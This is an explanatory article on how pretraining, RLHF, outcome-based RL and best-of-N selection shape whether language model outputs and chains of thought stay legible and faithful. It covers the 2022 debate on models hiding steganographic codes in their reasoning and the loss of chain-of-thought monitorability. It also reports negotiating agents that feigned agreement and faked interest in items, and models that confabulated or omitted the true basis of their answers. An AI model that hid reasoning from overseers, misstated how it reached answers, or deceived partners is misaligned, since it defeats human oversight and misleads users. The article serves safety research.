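# How training procedures affect whether language model outputs are legible to humans

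## What it means for model text to be legible, and how training shapes it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The legibility of that text is how easily a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, can follow it and spot its errors. Faithfulness is a separate property, which measures how well the reasoning a model states matches what led to its answer. People depend on both when they check a model's work by reading it, whether the text is a mathematical proof, an explanation of code, or the notes a model writes on the way to an answer. Developers seldom set either property directly, so both are mostly by-products of training. They depend on what the training method compares the text with. For example, one method compares it with text that people wrote, while another checks only whether the final answer is right.

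### Tokens and pretraining

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

Pretraining comes first. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the model predicts the next token of a very large body of mostly human text. For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the loss

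L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is a penalty for surprise. If the model gave the writer's actual token a probability of 0.5, that token adds about 0.7 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds about 4.6. The lowest average loss belongs to a model whose probabilities match how often writers really continue such a passage in each way. What comes out is the base model.

Truth and relevance affect this score only to the extent that the source text has them. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Nearly every clause is readable English, but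 the whole resembles scraps of web pages, which the model learned to imitate.

Base models write human-looking text because pretraining trains them to predict the next token in existing documents, and people chose nearly all of those tokens. The model doesn't compose the document during pretraining, so it can't insert a private abbreviation that might help with a calculation three lines later. Predicting that abbreviation would count as an error, and pretraining has no reward for later results that could offset it.

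During training, later tokens have some influence on what a model computes internally at earlier positions. In a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, the computation at each token can draw on activations from earlier positions (an activation is the vector of numbers the model holds at one layer and one token). Errors on later tokens therefore adjust the computation at earlier ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured the effect of removing these adjustments from training. On an artificial task that required advance preparation, the normal model's error fell almost to zero, while the restricted model did little better than one that always answered zero. On ordinary language, the difference was small for models the size of GPT-2, but it grew with scale and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion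 parameters. Pretraining can therefore teach a model to prepare for later text in its activations, but the target for each visible token is still the one in the human text.

### Training after pretraining

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on chosen example responses. Lambert explains that the loss is the same, except that developers exclude the prompt from it so that the model learns to answer questions rather than write them. The model still learns to imitate each token, which leaves little about its output undetermined, so the output's legibility depends on that of the examples. Other models can write these examples. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, used about a million, most of them generated by other models such as GPT-4o.

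Reinforcement learning (RL) drops the example text. The model writes its own outputs, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. In its simplest form the update follows

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ],

where x is the prompt, y the output, r its reward and π the model. The sum runs over every token of the output, and the same reward multiplies them all. A token near the start therefore gains from a success hundreds of tokens later, whether or not a person would have written it there.

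In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward predicts human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give them scores r₁ and r₂ such that the probability of preferring response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. RL then pushes the model towards high-scoring responses, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the model's outputs move away from those of the starting model, which has normally already had supervised fine-tuning. The reward applies to the response as a whole and doesn't require any particular wording, as long as people like the response. As Lambert points out, the preferred response only has to seem better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

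Outcome-based RL rewards only a checkable result, such as a final number that matches the answer key or a program that passes its tests. The order, length, vocabulary and even language of the text before that result can change as long as the result stays correct. Developers often add small extra rewards, and Lambert lists some for keeping to a fixed format and, in DeepSeek R1 and Mistral's Magistral among others, for not switching languages midway. But many teams have removed the KL penalty, one of the constraints that keep the model's writing close to the starting model's, to let the model explore.

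Best-of-N selection samples N outputs from a model and keeps the one a scorer rates highest, without changing the model's weights. Properties the scorer ignores can vary freely, but every candidate is text the model already had some chance of writing. As N grows, selection can reach rarer outputs. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected outputs, a method they call rejection sampling, which does change the weights.

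### Legibility and faithfulness

Suppose a model is asked "What is 48 × 25?" and reaches 1,200 by multiplying 48 by 100 and dividing by 4. Here are four things it might write.

| What the model writes | Legible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 is a quarter of 100. 48 × 100 = 4,800, and a quarter of that is 1,200. | Yes | Yes |
| 48 × 20 = 960 and 48 × 5 = 240. Together they make 1,200. | Yes | No |
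| 48 oo iv, 1200. | No | Yes |
| Lantern 48 over the the 25 marine, 1200. | No | No |

The sum of 960 and 240 correctly proves that 48 × 25 is 1,200, but it is not how the model got the answer, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal that. If the model offers the sum as an account of its reasoning, that account is a confabulation, meaning a fluent, plausible but false statement by a model about its reasoning, actions or inner state. The term does not imply an intention to deceive. A reader could recover the model's real method from the line with "oo" and "iv", but only by knowing that "oo" adds two zeros and "iv" divides by four, which few readers would guess.

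The table works only because it stipulates the route, which nobody can look up in a real model. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that researchers cannot measure faithfulness directly, because they cannot perfectly interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Researchers must test it indirectly, for instance by altering the written reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

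Whether the written steps are valid is a separate question. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses iGSM, a synthetic set of grade-school problems with known quantities and dependencies, so a program can check a model's written reasoning and identify why invalid reasoning fails. Such a check would pass the sum of 960 and 240. It can show that the written reasoning does not support the answer, but even when that reasoning is valid, it cannot show that the reasoning produced the answer.

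Researchers also define legibility differently. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a text legible when readers understand it well enough to spot any error. Emmons and colleagues ask only whether a person can follow the text, so a confused or mistaken argument may still get full marks. An easy-to-follow solution with a well-hidden error is legible under Emmons's definition but not under Kirchner's.

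### The chain of thought and the final answer

The chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Developers train reasoning models to write a long CoT before replying. The CoT is separate from the final answer, and many companies show users only a summary of it.

Training can treat the chain of thought and the final answer differently. In pure outcome-based RL, the reward depends only on the final answer, so training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to getting that answer right. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, compare the chain of thought in this respect to the model's activations. Because the chain of thought isn't scored, it may contain things that the reward would penalize in a final answer, such as a plan to exploit a flaw in a test, and this is useful to anyone overseeing the model.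 However, nothing in the reward keeps the chain of thought readable.

On their account, the text stays readable because pretraining gives models a "natural language prior", a habit of using written words much as people do. The transformer design also matters. Information for each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so any long enough sequence of dependent steps has to go through the written text. On hard enough problems, the text must therefore carry information that the model uses, but people may not be able to read it. Korbak and colleagues warned that legibility might not last. Pretraining followed by RLHF shaped models almost entirely using text that people had written or judged, and outcome-based RL does not.

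A reward for answers that look good can alter the style of the chain of thought even if only the answers are scored, because the same weights typically produce both. Developers can also reward the chain of thought directly, for example for being short or avoiding offensive content.

In the experiments of Kirchner and colleagues, the worked solution that led the model to its answer was also the solution that a checker read. They suggest using two models instead, so that one reasons in whatever way gives the best accuracy and the other turns that reasoning into a justification for people. This could restore legibility, but the justification might not be faithful, since it could be clear and still misdescribe the first model's reasoning.

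### How researchers measure legibility

The most direct way to measure legibility is to have people check model outputs under a time limit. Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to a grade-school mathematics problem and asked whether the solution was correct. The contractors worked without scratch paper, calculators or the internet, and were told to be lenient about language and concentrate on the mathematics. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would be right about half the time. The study collected 15,983 judgements, which suggests how expensive the method is. Results from 45-second checks of grade-school mathematics may not apply to experts who have hours to check a much harder argument.

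Using a model to score legibility is far cheaper. Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks a capable model to grade a chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and, separately, on coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. In one of their examples, a complete German explanation for an English question about a right triangle earns 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. To test the scorer, they encoded text or rewrote it in an invented language, and legibility fell from nearly 100% to between 0 and 50%.

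The weakness of this method is that the scorer is a model, and a capable model may follow text that a human reader cannot. The choice of scorer also makes some difference. When the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as the scorer, the legibility score of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%, while the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own text hardly changed. The team considered the two sets of results similar, and they are similar enough for spotting gibberish.

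Prompts also vary. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled RL to a trillion-parameter model, uses a model to judge which of two pieces of reasoning is more comprehensible. One of its three criteria is the absence of wrong intermediate results and unsupported claims, so the score depends partly on correctness. A clear but mistaken argument would lose marks for this but not under the rubric of Emmons and colleagues, so two papers can both report readable reasoning but measure different things.

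A newer approach measures how useful a text is to a weaker model. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off a strong model's reasoning at successive points, give each portion to a small model such as Phi-3-Mini, and record how often the small model reaches the correct answer. They call the result transfer utility. A bare "the answer is 5" is short and easy to read, but it gives the small model no steps to build on. A second version of the score penalizes reasoning whose help arrives all at once.

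Transfer utility measures how much a model's reasoning helps a small model make progress, which is not the same as how much it helps someone check that reasoning. Roytburg and colleagues found that on mathematics problems with planted errors, a small checking model raised fewer false alarms over the reasoning of models with higher transfer utility (rank correlation 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length). On graduate-level science questions, the link disappeared once they controlled for length, probably because a small model cannot verify a fact it does not know, however plainly the text states it. They ran no comparison with human readers, so how well transfer utility tracks legibility to people is still unknown.

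## Reward training and best-of-N selection before reasoning models, 2017 to 2022

Reinforcement learning degraded model text years before reasoning models existed. Researchers call this problem language drift, because a model's language moves away from the human language it first learned as it trains for a reward. The early cases involved small models and simple tasks, so their causes are easier to see than the causes of odd text in later systems.

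### Negotiating agents whose English drifted

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small neural networks at Facebook to bargain in English. Two agents see the same set of five to seven books, hats and balls and must divide it between them. Each has its own private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each agent. They exchange messages until one signals that they have a deal, and then each separately reports the split. If the reports differ, both score zero.

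The team first trained a network to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people. It wrote fluent English but conceded too easily. They then made two such networks negotiate with each other, rewarding each agent with the points it won. When both agents learned from these games, their messages diverged from human language. The paper prints no sample of these messages, but they probably diverged because the reward counted only points. Two agents that adapt to each other can use any wording that gets a good deal, including phrases no person would understand, as long as the partner has learned to respond to them.

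Lewis and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. They froze one of the agents, so the learner had to bargain with a partner that knew only human dialogue and could not pick up a new code. They also made one supervised update on human text after every four RL updates. The resulting drift was small. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on held-out human dialogues. A perplexity of 5.47 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five or six equally likely tokens. The team cautioned that the increase might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English. When the trained agent played the imitation model, it averaged 7.1 points to the imitation model's 4.2, whereas two imitation models playing each other averaged about 5.5 each.

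They also tried a method that left the model's weights unchanged. Before each message, the program sampled 10 candidates from the imitation model, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the highest expected score. This is best-of-N selection applied to each message, with N = 10. It scored 7.3 against the imitation model's 5.1, slightly better than RL. It also changed what the agent said far more than RL did. When the team ranked 2,083 human messages by how readily each system would send them, the message a person had actually sent ranked 522nd on average for the imitation model, 518th after RL and 844th with selection. The imitation model still wrote all the candidates, so every message sent was one that model could produce on its own.

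Neither method prevented agents from writing messages that were easy to read but misleading. The agent that combined RL with selection often opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. The suggested explanation is that in the human dialogues, people usually said these things at the end, when the other side rarely argued further, so the agent learned that they help get an offer accepted. Agents also pretended to want an item worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it.

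### Summaries pushed too far against a learned reward

Unlike the negotiators' reward, which did not depend on readers, a reward based on human judgement keeps text readable up to a point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models of up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. They fitted their reward model to a dataset that grew to 64,832 human comparisons.

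At moderate strength, training with a reward for human approval produced better and more legible summaries than training by imitation. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Labellers also rated the RLHF models' summaries higher than the supervised models' for coherence, which the instructions defined as how easy a summary is to read on its own.

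The team then trained a series of models against an earlier version of the reward model, with weaker and weaker restraints, and asked labellers to compare the results with the human summaries. Quality rose, levelled off and then fell, while the reward model predicted a continued rise. In the end its scores were anti-correlated with human preferences, an effect researchers call over-optimisation.

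The most heavily trained model in the series produced unnatural, misspelled text. Its summary of a post by a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The rest included worries about the effect on the lease "both financially and relationally", profanity aimed at the landlord, and a closing "pls halp". The summaries of posts about gymnastics, old scars and an idle colleague follow nearly the same template, in which someone is stubborn or insistent, an attempt at compromise has failed, progress of some kind suffers, and the writer begs for a change. Stiennon and colleagues noted that the rough gist of each post survives. The summaries are therefore still partly legible, though much worse than the text the model wrote before RL.

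The reward model was trained on summaries written by people and by fairly ordinary models, which were nothing like the over-optimised summaries. Its scores for such text were therefore unreliable, and RL favoured text that it scored too highly. Some of its errors also appeared on normal text. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The over-optimised summaries are long for what they convey, which is consistent with this bias towards length.

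### What the KL penalty does

The restraint that Stiennon and colleagues varied was the KL penalty. For a post x and summary y, the full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ],

where r is the reward model's score, π the model in training, π₀ the supervised model it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. A summary that π writes far more often than π₀ would loses reward. The team gave two reasons for the extra term. It stops the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those that the reward model saw in its own training.

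It is possible to work out exactly which model this reward favours. Leave out x for brevity. On average the penalty equals β times the KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ_y π(y) log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ],

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training therefore tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π₀).

Now define a new distribution by reweighting the starting model:

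π*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. Put that into J, and the terms in π₀ cancel:

J(π) = β log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. So the best model under this objective is the starting model with every output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

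A small β therefore allows enormous changes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.05. At the optimum, the probability of a correct output relative to a wrong one is multiplied by e^20, or about 485 million. A model that was initially correct 10% of the time would then be wrong about once in 54 million attempts.

The other consequence is that if two outputs earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the starting model is 10,000 times as likely to write a correct solution in clear prose as another correct solution in a private shorthand, so is the optimal model. A reward for correctness alone therefore doesn't favour illegible text at this optimum, however small β is.

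That result compares single outputs, but a whole style of writing can still become more common if it is more often correct. Suppose the starting model uses shorthand in 1% of its solutions and gets half of those right, but gets only 10% of its prose solutions right. Correct shorthand solutions then make up 0.5% of its outputs, and correct solutions of both kinds make up 10.4%. At the optimum nearly all outputs are correct, so shorthand's share is about 0.5/10.4, or 4.8%. Shorthand becomes almost five times as common because it is correlated with correct answers, whether or not it helps produce them.

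With a learned reward, the same arithmetic can make outputs less legible. If the reward model mistakenly scores the "pls halp" template one point above a sensible summary, the template gains the same factor of e^20 at β = 0.05. The penalty limits the effect of each point whether or not the score is correct, which is why a larger β protected the summaries.

Real training also never reaches π* exactly, because it uses a finite number of samples and steps, and it may strengthen habits that happened to accompany success. If developers remove the penalty, every mixture of correct outputs earns the same top score, so the objective no longer favors the starting model's style. The resulting mixture then depends on how training proceeds. The derivation therefore doesn't rule out the mixed-language reasoning that appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an RL-trained model of 2025, but it implies that a correctness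 reward alone doesn't explain it.

### How far best-of-N selection can move a model

Best-of-N selection has a stricter limit, which holds for any scorer. Let A be any class of outputs, such as gibberish, and let p be the probability that the base model produces something in A. Selection can return a member of A only if at least one of the N samples belongs to it. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than N·p. So

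P(selected output is in A) ≤ N·p.

Best-of-N selection can make an output, or a class of outputs, at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model writes gibberish once in a million answers, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, or about once in 15,600 answers. The rate gets that high only if the scorer rates gibberish above everything else. If the scores don't depend on whether an answer is gibberish, the rate stays at one in a million.

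The KL divergence of best-of-N also has a simple formula. Assume that no two outputs ever get the same score, and describe each output by its rank u, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. For a random output, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has the highest of N such values, which has probability density N·u^(N−1). Since the base model's density is 1, this is also the factor by which selection changes an output's probability. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

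KL = ∫₀¹ N·u^(N−1) · log(N·u^(N−1)) du = log N − (N − 1)/N.

At N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.17 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, though researchers had long quoted it as exact. It is not exact because real models can produce the same output more than once. If a model always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the true divergence is zero, but the formula still gives 3.17. For long texts, where two samples are almost never identical, the formula is close to exact.

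Stiennon and colleagues took their samples of degraded text from a summariser that RL had moved to a KL divergence of 250 nats from its supervised start. Best-of-N selection would need an N of around 10^109 to reach the same divergence, according to the formula for its KL. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so the divergence comes to roughly 5 nats per token. RL had therefore made a typical token of the summary about 150 times as likely as it was under the supervised model.

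Two methods with equal KL divergence from the base model can differ in how well they limit illegible text. KL is an average over outputs, so most of a model's divergence can come from one rare kind of text. If the base model writes gibberish in one answer in a million, a model only 3.17 nats away could in principle write it in 27% of its answers. Best-of-64 has the same divergence but can't write it in more than 0.0064%. The optimum of KL-penalised RL has a similar limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. That limit equals 64 only when β is about 0.24, and at β = 0.05 it is the 485 million given earlier.

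Best-of-N selection also gives weaker protection if developers train on the results. Suppose they fine-tune the model on its best-of-N outputs, sample from the new model, select again, and repeat this k times. If each round of fine-tuning reproduced the selected distribution exactly, the factors would multiply and the bound would become N^k. With N = 64, the gibberish that began at one in a million could reach 0.4% after two rounds and 26% after three. After four rounds the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits how common the gibberish could become. Even the N^k bound isn't guaranteed in practice, because fine-tuning changes weights that all outputs share and can make text that was never selected more likely.

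### Over-optimisation under the two methods

Best-of-N can over-optimise too. Stiennon and colleagues used it to select summaries by ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People's preference for the selected summaries peaked early and then declined. It peaked later and much higher when the researchers selected summaries with their learned reward models instead.

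Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the most careful comparison of the period. Human labels are too expensive for hundreds of such curves, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised language models against the proxies by RL or best-of-N, and tracked the gold score throughout. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score followed

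best-of-N: d·(a − b·d)

RL: d·(a − b·log d),

with the constants a and b fitted separately for each method and each size of proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. Larger proxies put off the decline.

Best-of-N reached its peak gold score within a few nats of KL divergence, and even N = 60,000 amounts to only about 10 nats. RL needed far more KL both to achieve the same improvement and to over-optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. The results were much more alike when they compared the methods at equal proxy scores. RL initially needed a higher proxy score to match best-of-N's gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

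Measured by the judge's scores, best-of-N could go wrong about as badly as RL, which complicates any claim that selection is simply safer. Its advantage is that even its bad outputs are ones the base model might have written anyway. The gold model scored only quality, and the study didn't measure whether people could follow the text, so it can't settle how the two methods compare on legibility.

In the study's set-up, a KL penalty let RL reach a higher proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was much like that of stopping training earlier. The researchers warned that this might depend on the training settings. If it holds more widely, developers who want to keep the text close to human writing can get much of the penalty's benefit by training for less time.

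### Wrong answers that the bound lets through

The best-of-N bound is useful only for text that the base model rarely writes, and persuasive mistakes aren't rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a hard question are wrong but very convincing. With 64 samples, the upper bound on the chance of selecting such an answer is 64 × 5%, or 320%, which is no restriction. The chance that at least one of the samples is such an answer is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. If the scorer rates convincing answers above correct ones, selection will return a convincing mistake almost every time.

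Such an answer would be easy to follow, and so legible as Emmons and colleagues use the term. It would be the least legible text in the sample as Kirchner and colleagues use it, because selection would have picked it for hiding its error well. The same applies to the feigned concessions in the bargaining experiments. Best-of-N is better at preserving ordinary vocabulary and grammar than at preserving readers' ability to judge the text accurately.

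The bound is also relative to the model that produces the samples. If that model has already been trained with RL and often writes in an odd style, many of the samples available for selection will be odd.

### The 2022 argument that models would reason in plain sight

By late 2022 the leading chatbots all depended on RLHF, and prompting a model to reason step by step had become a standard way to improve its answers. In November of that year Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, predicted that people would be able to read a human-level model's chain of thought to understand how it does complicated tasks, provided that the model had learned only from next-token prediction. He thought this kind of oversight would not work on models trained with RLHF.

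Roger's argument starts from a limit that Korbak and colleagues later described. A model can take only a fixed number of steps in a row to produce one token, so a long enough calculation has to go through the written text. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, has 96 layers, so it can take 96 steps in a row for one token, but up to about 9,600 over a hundred tokens of reasoning. Roger compared the computation within one token to human intuition, and the chain of thought to deliberate thinking.

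Roger thought that a chain of thought helps a pretrained model because the model imitates people, who put useful information into their written reasoning. Human text contains very little reasoning that a determined reader couldn't decipher. To write in a hidden code, a pretrained model would have to work out both why and how to do so within a single token's computation. Roger thought this would be too hard for models of about human ability, so any such plan would have to appear in readable text first.

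A commenter added a stronger reason why pretraining wouldn't teach such a code. The model never reads its own output during pretraining, so a coded hint in that output could not help it later. The parts of the network that write the code and those that read it would also have to develop together, since training would reward neither one alone.

Another commenter objected that human text often records the results of long thinking without the thinking itself. An answer sheet for a mathematics test lists only the answers, so training a model to predict it encourages the model to do the working internally. Roger replied that his claim was about models of roughly human ability. A vastly stronger model might do everything without written reasoning, but he expected dangerous or very useful abilities to arrive first in models that still needed it. He also predicted that models without a chain of thought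 would remain very bad at tasks that people can't do by intuition, even after a great deal of training.

The second doubt was whether models use written reasoning the way people do. The commenter quoted worked examples from an automatically built prompt. In one, a car that took 20 hours to cover a distance at 60 km/h has to cover it in 10 hours. The "reasoning" states that the car must go six times as fast, at 360 km/h, and then picks the option "120 km/h". Prompts containing such nonsense could beat some that people had written carefully. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied that even a wrong example shows a model the expected format and range of answers. Roger was less troubled, noting that no one had seen models generate absurd reasoning of their own that helped them, which was what his argument ruled out. The examples do show that reasoning in a prompt can help for reasons unrelated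 to its logic.

### The case that RLHF would produce hidden codes

Roger gave two reasons for expecting RLHF to end this transparency. If people see and score only the final answer, nothing requires the reasoning to be understandable. If they score the reasoning too, a model can get a higher score by secretly using information that they would penalize it for using. He expected RLHF to teach models steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. He also thought the problem could spread, because a new model trained on web pages containing such text would have to learn the code to predict them, even if it never went through RL itself.

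Branwen proposed a detailed mechanism in the comments, after ChatGPT's release. Raters like answers that are both short and correct, but a model often can't give one to a hard question because it needs written steps to get the answer right. However, many tokens in a polite reply are easy to predict, which leaves the model with spare computation while producing them.

Suppose the question is 42 × 42, and a model gives similar probabilities to two answers. By chance, writing "a" in its opening sentence makes the smaller answer slightly more likely, while writing "an" makes the larger one slightly more likely. The model writes "a" and gives the smaller answer, which is correct. RL then reinforces the whole output, including both the "a" and the link between that word and the answer. If this happens often enough, commas and other small choices could also come to encode information, until a bland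 introduction carries the intermediate results of a calculation.

Pretraining could not build such a code because it doesn't reward early words for contributing to a later success. Branwen predicted that steganography, "or something even stranger", would emerge within a few years. He also predicted that larger models would pick up a deliberately planted code more readily than small ones. He thought that once a code existed anywhere, later models would learn it from the internet and keep it.

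Another participant doubted that training would push models this way. They said that RLHF had made answers longer, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, would explain its steps even when it gave the right answer at the start. Hiding a code in polite filler would also take a lot of filler, which raters who dislike length would dislike too. A company that wanted short answers could let one model reason at length and have a second summarise the result, leaving little to gain from a code. Branwen replied that the right comparison was with an equally accurate base model, and that hurried raters would still favour whatever was short and easy to check. The participant later pointed out that OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, released in 2024, produced long reasoning and a separate summary for the user, much as they had suggested.

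The two sides disagreed more about incentives than about what RL can do. Branwen's mechanism requires a reward for brevity on text that the model also uses to work out its answer. That pressure disappears when the reasoning can be any length and is not scored itself. The weaker of Roger's two reasons, that nothing in the reward requires the reasoning to be readable, still applies.

Branwen later argued for a more basic limit, that even without RLHF a system can't simultaneously have superhuman ability, reasoning text that accurately records its thinking, and reasoning text that people can fully understand. His example was a table of solved chess endgames, which gives the best move in every position. Many of those moves may have no short explanation, only a huge number of variations. An explanation in ordinary chess terms would be readable but would leave out most of what makes the move correct.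 One reply was that much useful work needs only human-level ability, so developers could do without superhuman ability for some time and keep the other two properties.

### Where best-of-N and distillation fit

The commenter who had raised the answer sheet also asked about methods between imitation and RL, including best-of-N selection. They asked whether best-of-N sampling from an imitator of people would be safer than an equally able model trained with RLHF. They noted that if each output has some non-negative cost, the expected cost under best-of-N is at most N times that of the base model. This holds because no output becomes more than N times as likely.

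Roger answered that he expected best-of-N selection to be much safer than RL. He said RL gives a model opportunities for "coordination with itself". Over many updates, the model can establish a convention in one part of its output and learn to exploit it in another, as in Branwen's example. Best-of-N selection doesn't allow this because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. A code would have to be present in the base model by accident, and selection could make it at most N times as common.

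Distillation, training one model to imitate the outputs of another, is harder to classify. The commenter asked why one couldn't turn every RL task into next-token prediction on the successful attempts. As with any supervised fine-tuning, the result would depend on who wrote the examples. Roger's argument for readable reasoning would still apply if people wrote them. But if they came from a model trained by RL, the student would learn to reproduce whatever conventions that model had developed, which is how he feared codes would spread.

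Repeatedly selecting outputs and retraining on them falls in between. The first round selects from text the base model wrote, and each later round selects from text that earlier selection has already shaped, so the process gradually becomes more like RL. Roger accepted that there was a wide range between pure prediction and pure RL, and said he couldn't draw a clear boundary within it.

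## Readable explanations that misstate how the answer was reached, 2023 to 2026

Roger predicted in 2022 both that people would be able to read a model's chain of thought and that reading it would show them how the model works. From 2023 onwards, researchers found many exceptions to the second claim, which is about faithfulness, by changing the prompt, changing the reasoning or looking inside the model.

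### An addition explained the wrong way

The simplest example comes from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which examines how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. The researchers track features, which are patterns of activation that represent recognisable ideas, and work out which features lead to which others. One group of features estimates that the total is near 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

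When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, its explanation described a correct method that it had not used. This was the usual school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

Pretraining may explain the mismatch. To lower the loss on text such as "36 + 59 = 95", the model needs some internal method that yields 95, and any method will do. To lower the loss on explanations of sums, it has to predict what people write, and people write about carrying digits. The loss doesn't depend on whether the explanation matches the method, which exists only in the model's weights. A perfect imitator of human explanations would therefore misdescribe its own method whenever that method differed from a person's. Supervised fine-tuning on example explanations doesn't correct this. Anthropic offered this only as a possible explanation, and Claude 3.5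 Haiku had also been through further training.

The model also gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce the answer. If the model had written the carrying steps first and relied on them, the same sentences could have been faithful.

However, writing the steps before the answer doesn't guarantee that they match the model's computation. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had first found the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint to choose intermediate steps that would lead to it. The missing cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the two addition paths, because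 the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also took a few hours of human effort.

### Tests on models trained with human feedback

Two years earlier, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) had studied the same problem without looking inside the model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they put a bias into the worked examples that came before a question. For instance, the correct option might be (A) in every example. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chain of thought gave some other reason and didn't mention the examples.

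Turpin and colleagues had designed their prompts to mislead the model. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much a model uses its written reasoning on ordinary questions. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model Anthropic had trained with RLHF, and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, with an average length of four sentences. They then altered the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed.

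In the first test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In the second, they had another model rewrite one sentence to include a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. In its original reasoning, the model multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%, so it was clearly using its written reasoning in this case.

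Each score below is roughly the share of answers that changed when the team cut or altered the reasoning, averaged over all the places where they did so.

| Task | Score after cutting | Score after a planted mistake | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
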